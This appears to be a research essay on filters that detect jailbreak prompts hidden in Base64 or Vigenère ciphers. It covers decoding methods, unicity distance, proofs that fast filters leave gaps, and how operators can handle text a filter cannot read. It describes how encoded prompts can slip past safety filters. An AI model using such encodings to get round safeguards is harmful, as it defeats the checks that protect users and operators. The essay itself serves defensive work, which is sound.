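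However, the rule Ahmed and colleagues publish for spotting Base64 is very loose, because any four letters in a row satisfy it. A practical version would also need to check that the decoded text is readable.

The detector in *Recursive language models for jailbreak detection* also decodes only Base64-like passages, and it keeps the original text alongside the decoded version. It splits the text into overlapping segments, classifies each one with a language model, and combines the results. Keeping the original is sensible because a decoder may mistake ordinary words for encoded text and turn them into nonsense, and a filter that received only the decoded version would then miss the real prompt. But each extra version of a prompt is another chance for a false alarm.

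This detector wrongly flagged between 0% and 2% of 200 harmless prompts, depending on the language model it used, and processing took up to three times as long as the baseline. A language model wrote the harmless prompts, and the study gives no separate hit rate for encoded prompts. None of the three decoding systems has a published false alarm rate for harmless encoded text, the figure an operator would most need to choose between decoding and blocking.

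### Extending the method to Vigenère text

None of these decoders handles a Vigenère cipher. The classical tests could supply the missing step:

1. Isolate the suspicious passage, for example with a sliding window, because plain English mixed into the columns would distort their letter counts.
2. Use the column-wise index to list the most likely periods.
3. For each period, treat every column as a Caesar cipher and find the shift that best fits English.
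4. Put the columns back together and score the result on its letter pairs.
5. If the best result reads as language, give it to the filter together with the original. If none does, record the text as unread.

The filter can try every period from 1 to 15 instead of relying on one estimate, which even the best published method gets wrong for about a quarter of texts with 200 to 299 letters. This means solving 120 columns with 26 shifts each, or 3,120 scores, which a computer can calculate almost instantly. A multiple of the true period also works if the text is long enough, because it just repeats the key, as in EVERYEVERY.

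Hoare's remark under the keyword SYSTEM shows how step 3 works. Its 205 letters make six columns. The solver can score each possible shift with Friedman's most-frequent-letters test:

| Key letter | Letters in the column | Common letters, correct shift | Common letters, best wrong shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 35 | 26 | 20 |
| Y | 34 | 25 | 19 |
| S | 34 | 30 | 26 |
| T | 34 | 22 | 18 |
| E | 34 | 27 | 21 |
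| M | 34 | 25 | 18 |

The correct shift ranks first in every column, so the solver recovers the keyword and the whole text. With only the first 60 letters, or ten per column, the correct shift ranks first alone in three columns and ties for first with at least one wrong shift in the other three. The ties leave 20 possible keys. A solver could decipher the text with each key and use letter pairs to pick the best result, so it could probably recover even this shorter text.

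Letter pairs are essential in steps 4 and 5 because single-letter counts are no longer a fair test. The solver chose each shift to make the letters look like English, so the result will have fairly English letter counts even if the input was an encryption key. This bias grows with the width, because each column has fewer letters and the solver has more shifts to choose. With one letter per column, the solver could turn any input into a row of Es. Pair scores are less biased, but an operator should still set the pass mark by running the solver on real keys, codes and images to see how high their false solutions score.

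A filter can also try likely keys directly. If the keyword is an ordinary word, a list of 50,000 words might well contain it. If the user wrote the key in the prompt so that the main model could use it, the filter only needs to try each word of the prompt. Both searches avoid estimating the period and can succeed on texts too short for the column method. The longer list needs a stricter pass mark, though, because at the error rate Kimball measured for his scoring method, 50,000 wrong keys would produce about four false solutions.

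### Unicity distance

In 1949, Claude Shannon introduced the unicity distance to measure how short a ciphertext can be before no method can solve it. It is the length at which, on average, only one key gives a readable text.

The first five letters of the Vigenère example, LFWKI, show why very short texts have no unique solution. They decipher to THERE with the key SYSTE and to WATER with the key PFDGR. Some five-letter key will produce any five-letter word, so the right word can't be identified from the ciphertext alone.

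Longer texts rule out wrong keys because most strings of letters are not language. A letter from an even alphabet carries $\log_2 26$, or 4.7, bits of information. In long English texts, a letter carries only about 1.5 bits, because the letters around it make it partly predictable. The difference, 3.2 bits, is the redundancy $D$ of each letter. If the key carries $H$ bits, the unicity distance is

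$$U = \frac{H}{D}$$

A Vigenère key of $d$ random letters carries $4.7d$ bits, so

$$U = \frac{4.7\,d}{3.2} \approx 1.5\,d$$

In theory, a solver needs about 1.5 letters of text for each random key letter, or nine letters for a six-letter key. For a scrambled alphabet, which carries 88.4 bits, the solver needs about 28 letters.

Practical solvers need far more than this. The value of 3.2 bits assumes a solver that knows everything predictable about English, including grammar and sense, and has enough text to use it. For LFWKI, the formula predicts about 180 readable solutions, but English has thousands of five-letter words, and each of them is a solution. A few isolated letters have much less redundancy than a long text.

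The column method discards even more information. The letters in a column were not adjacent in the plaintext, so the solver can use only their individual frequencies. Based on those frequencies alone, a letter of English carries about 4.2 bits, which leaves a redundancy of only 0.5 bits. The same formula then gives about nine letters per key letter, six times as many as before, and at that length the correct shift is still far from certain. The solver also has to get every column right, and if each of six columns has a 90% chance of being correct, all six will be correct only 53% of the time. Letter pairs can often reveal which column is wrong.

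If a prompt is shorter than the unicity distance, the main model can't work out the text from the ciphertext alone either. The difficult prompts are long enough to have only one solution but too short or too complex for the filter's solver to find it.

### The gap between filter and model

A filter has to use less computation than the model it protects, or it would double the computation needed for every answer. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) explains that cryptographers see this as a weakness because some texts will take more computation to decode than the filter can use, but not more than the model can.

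Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved this formally in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, they show that for some language models, any filter much faster than the model will fail to distinguish certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. The assumption is that some problems take a known minimum time to solve, so a filter that stops sooner gets no information about the answer. The theorem also requires the filter to accept innocent prompts with high probability, since otherwise it could block every harmful prompt by rejecting everything.

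The result concerns what a filter can guarantee, not how often real filters fail. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model they construct for the proof may behave in a contrived way. A Vigenère cipher is also much easier to solve than the problems in the proof. A laptop can solve a text of a few hundred letters in well under a second, so a filter that misses such a text does so because it lacks a solver.

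In 2026 general-purpose models became very good at breaking harder ciphers. According to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), an engineer used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to solve an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours, and needed to learn very little about codebreaking. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved historical ciphers, said in October that people had cracked most of the list with AI since mid-September. Schneier (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message*, quotes an account of the same model choosing an unbroken message from the German Enigma machine, writing software to simulate the machine, and finding the key.

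An input filter has far less time than that. Ahmed and colleagues say that real-time systems usually need a response in under 100 milliseconds, and six hours is 216,000 times as long. A chatbot wouldn't normally spend six hours on one reply either, but a model working as an agent might. A fixed list of decoders therefore covers a shrinking share of the encodings the main model could decode if it tried.

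Sending flagged prompts to a slower model narrows the gap considerably. That model can be as capable as the main one because it processes only a small share of the traffic. But a fast filter still has to select the prompts, and the theorem applies to that filter too. This matters less for classical ciphers, because their output looks so unlike ordinary writing. The filter only has to detect that a text is unusual, which takes far less computation than deciphering it.

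### Text that the filter cannot read

An operator can refuse text that the filter can't decode, or hold it for review. Quanta Magazine also notes that a filter could try to ban anything that looks too strange. Such a rule would stop a Vigenère text that defeats the solver. It wouldn't stop every harmful prompt, because those in Ball and colleagues' proof look just like innocent ones to a fast filter. Senders can also adapt to a known test, and the US standards agency NIST has announced a proof that no fixed set of guardrails can stop every adaptive prompt.

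The rule would also mostly affect people who aren't hiding anything. In the earlier invented example, a million prompts included 100 Vigenère texts and 5,000 keys or other random strings. If the solver could read 80 of the Vigenère texts, refusing everything unreadable would stop the other 20 but also block the 5,000 random strings, or 250 for each ciphertext stopped. Many of those strings would come from programmers who need help with a configuration file or a web page.

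Milder responses are possible. The filter could ignore a key or an image when the rest of the prompt explains why it is there, and ask about an unexplained block of letters. The operator could also let the main model answer and then screen the answer, which doesn't require decoding the request. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Xin and colleagues in which at least one filter caught nearly every jailbreak when the system screened both inputs and outputs. Ball and colleagues prove that output filters also have limits, but a system that screens inputs too has two chances to catch a harmful exchange.

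How many honest users an operator turns away by refusing unreadable text depends on what the chatbot is for. Yang and colleagues developed DecipherGuard with Transurban, a toll-road company that runs a virtual assistant for its customers. Someone asking about a toll bill has little reason to write in cipher, so the company could refuse such text and turn away almost no honest users. The same rule would turn away far more of them on a general-purpose assistant that helps with code, puzzles and foreign languages. Decoding the text first, and sending whatever remains unreadable to a more capable model, is therefore much more useful there.
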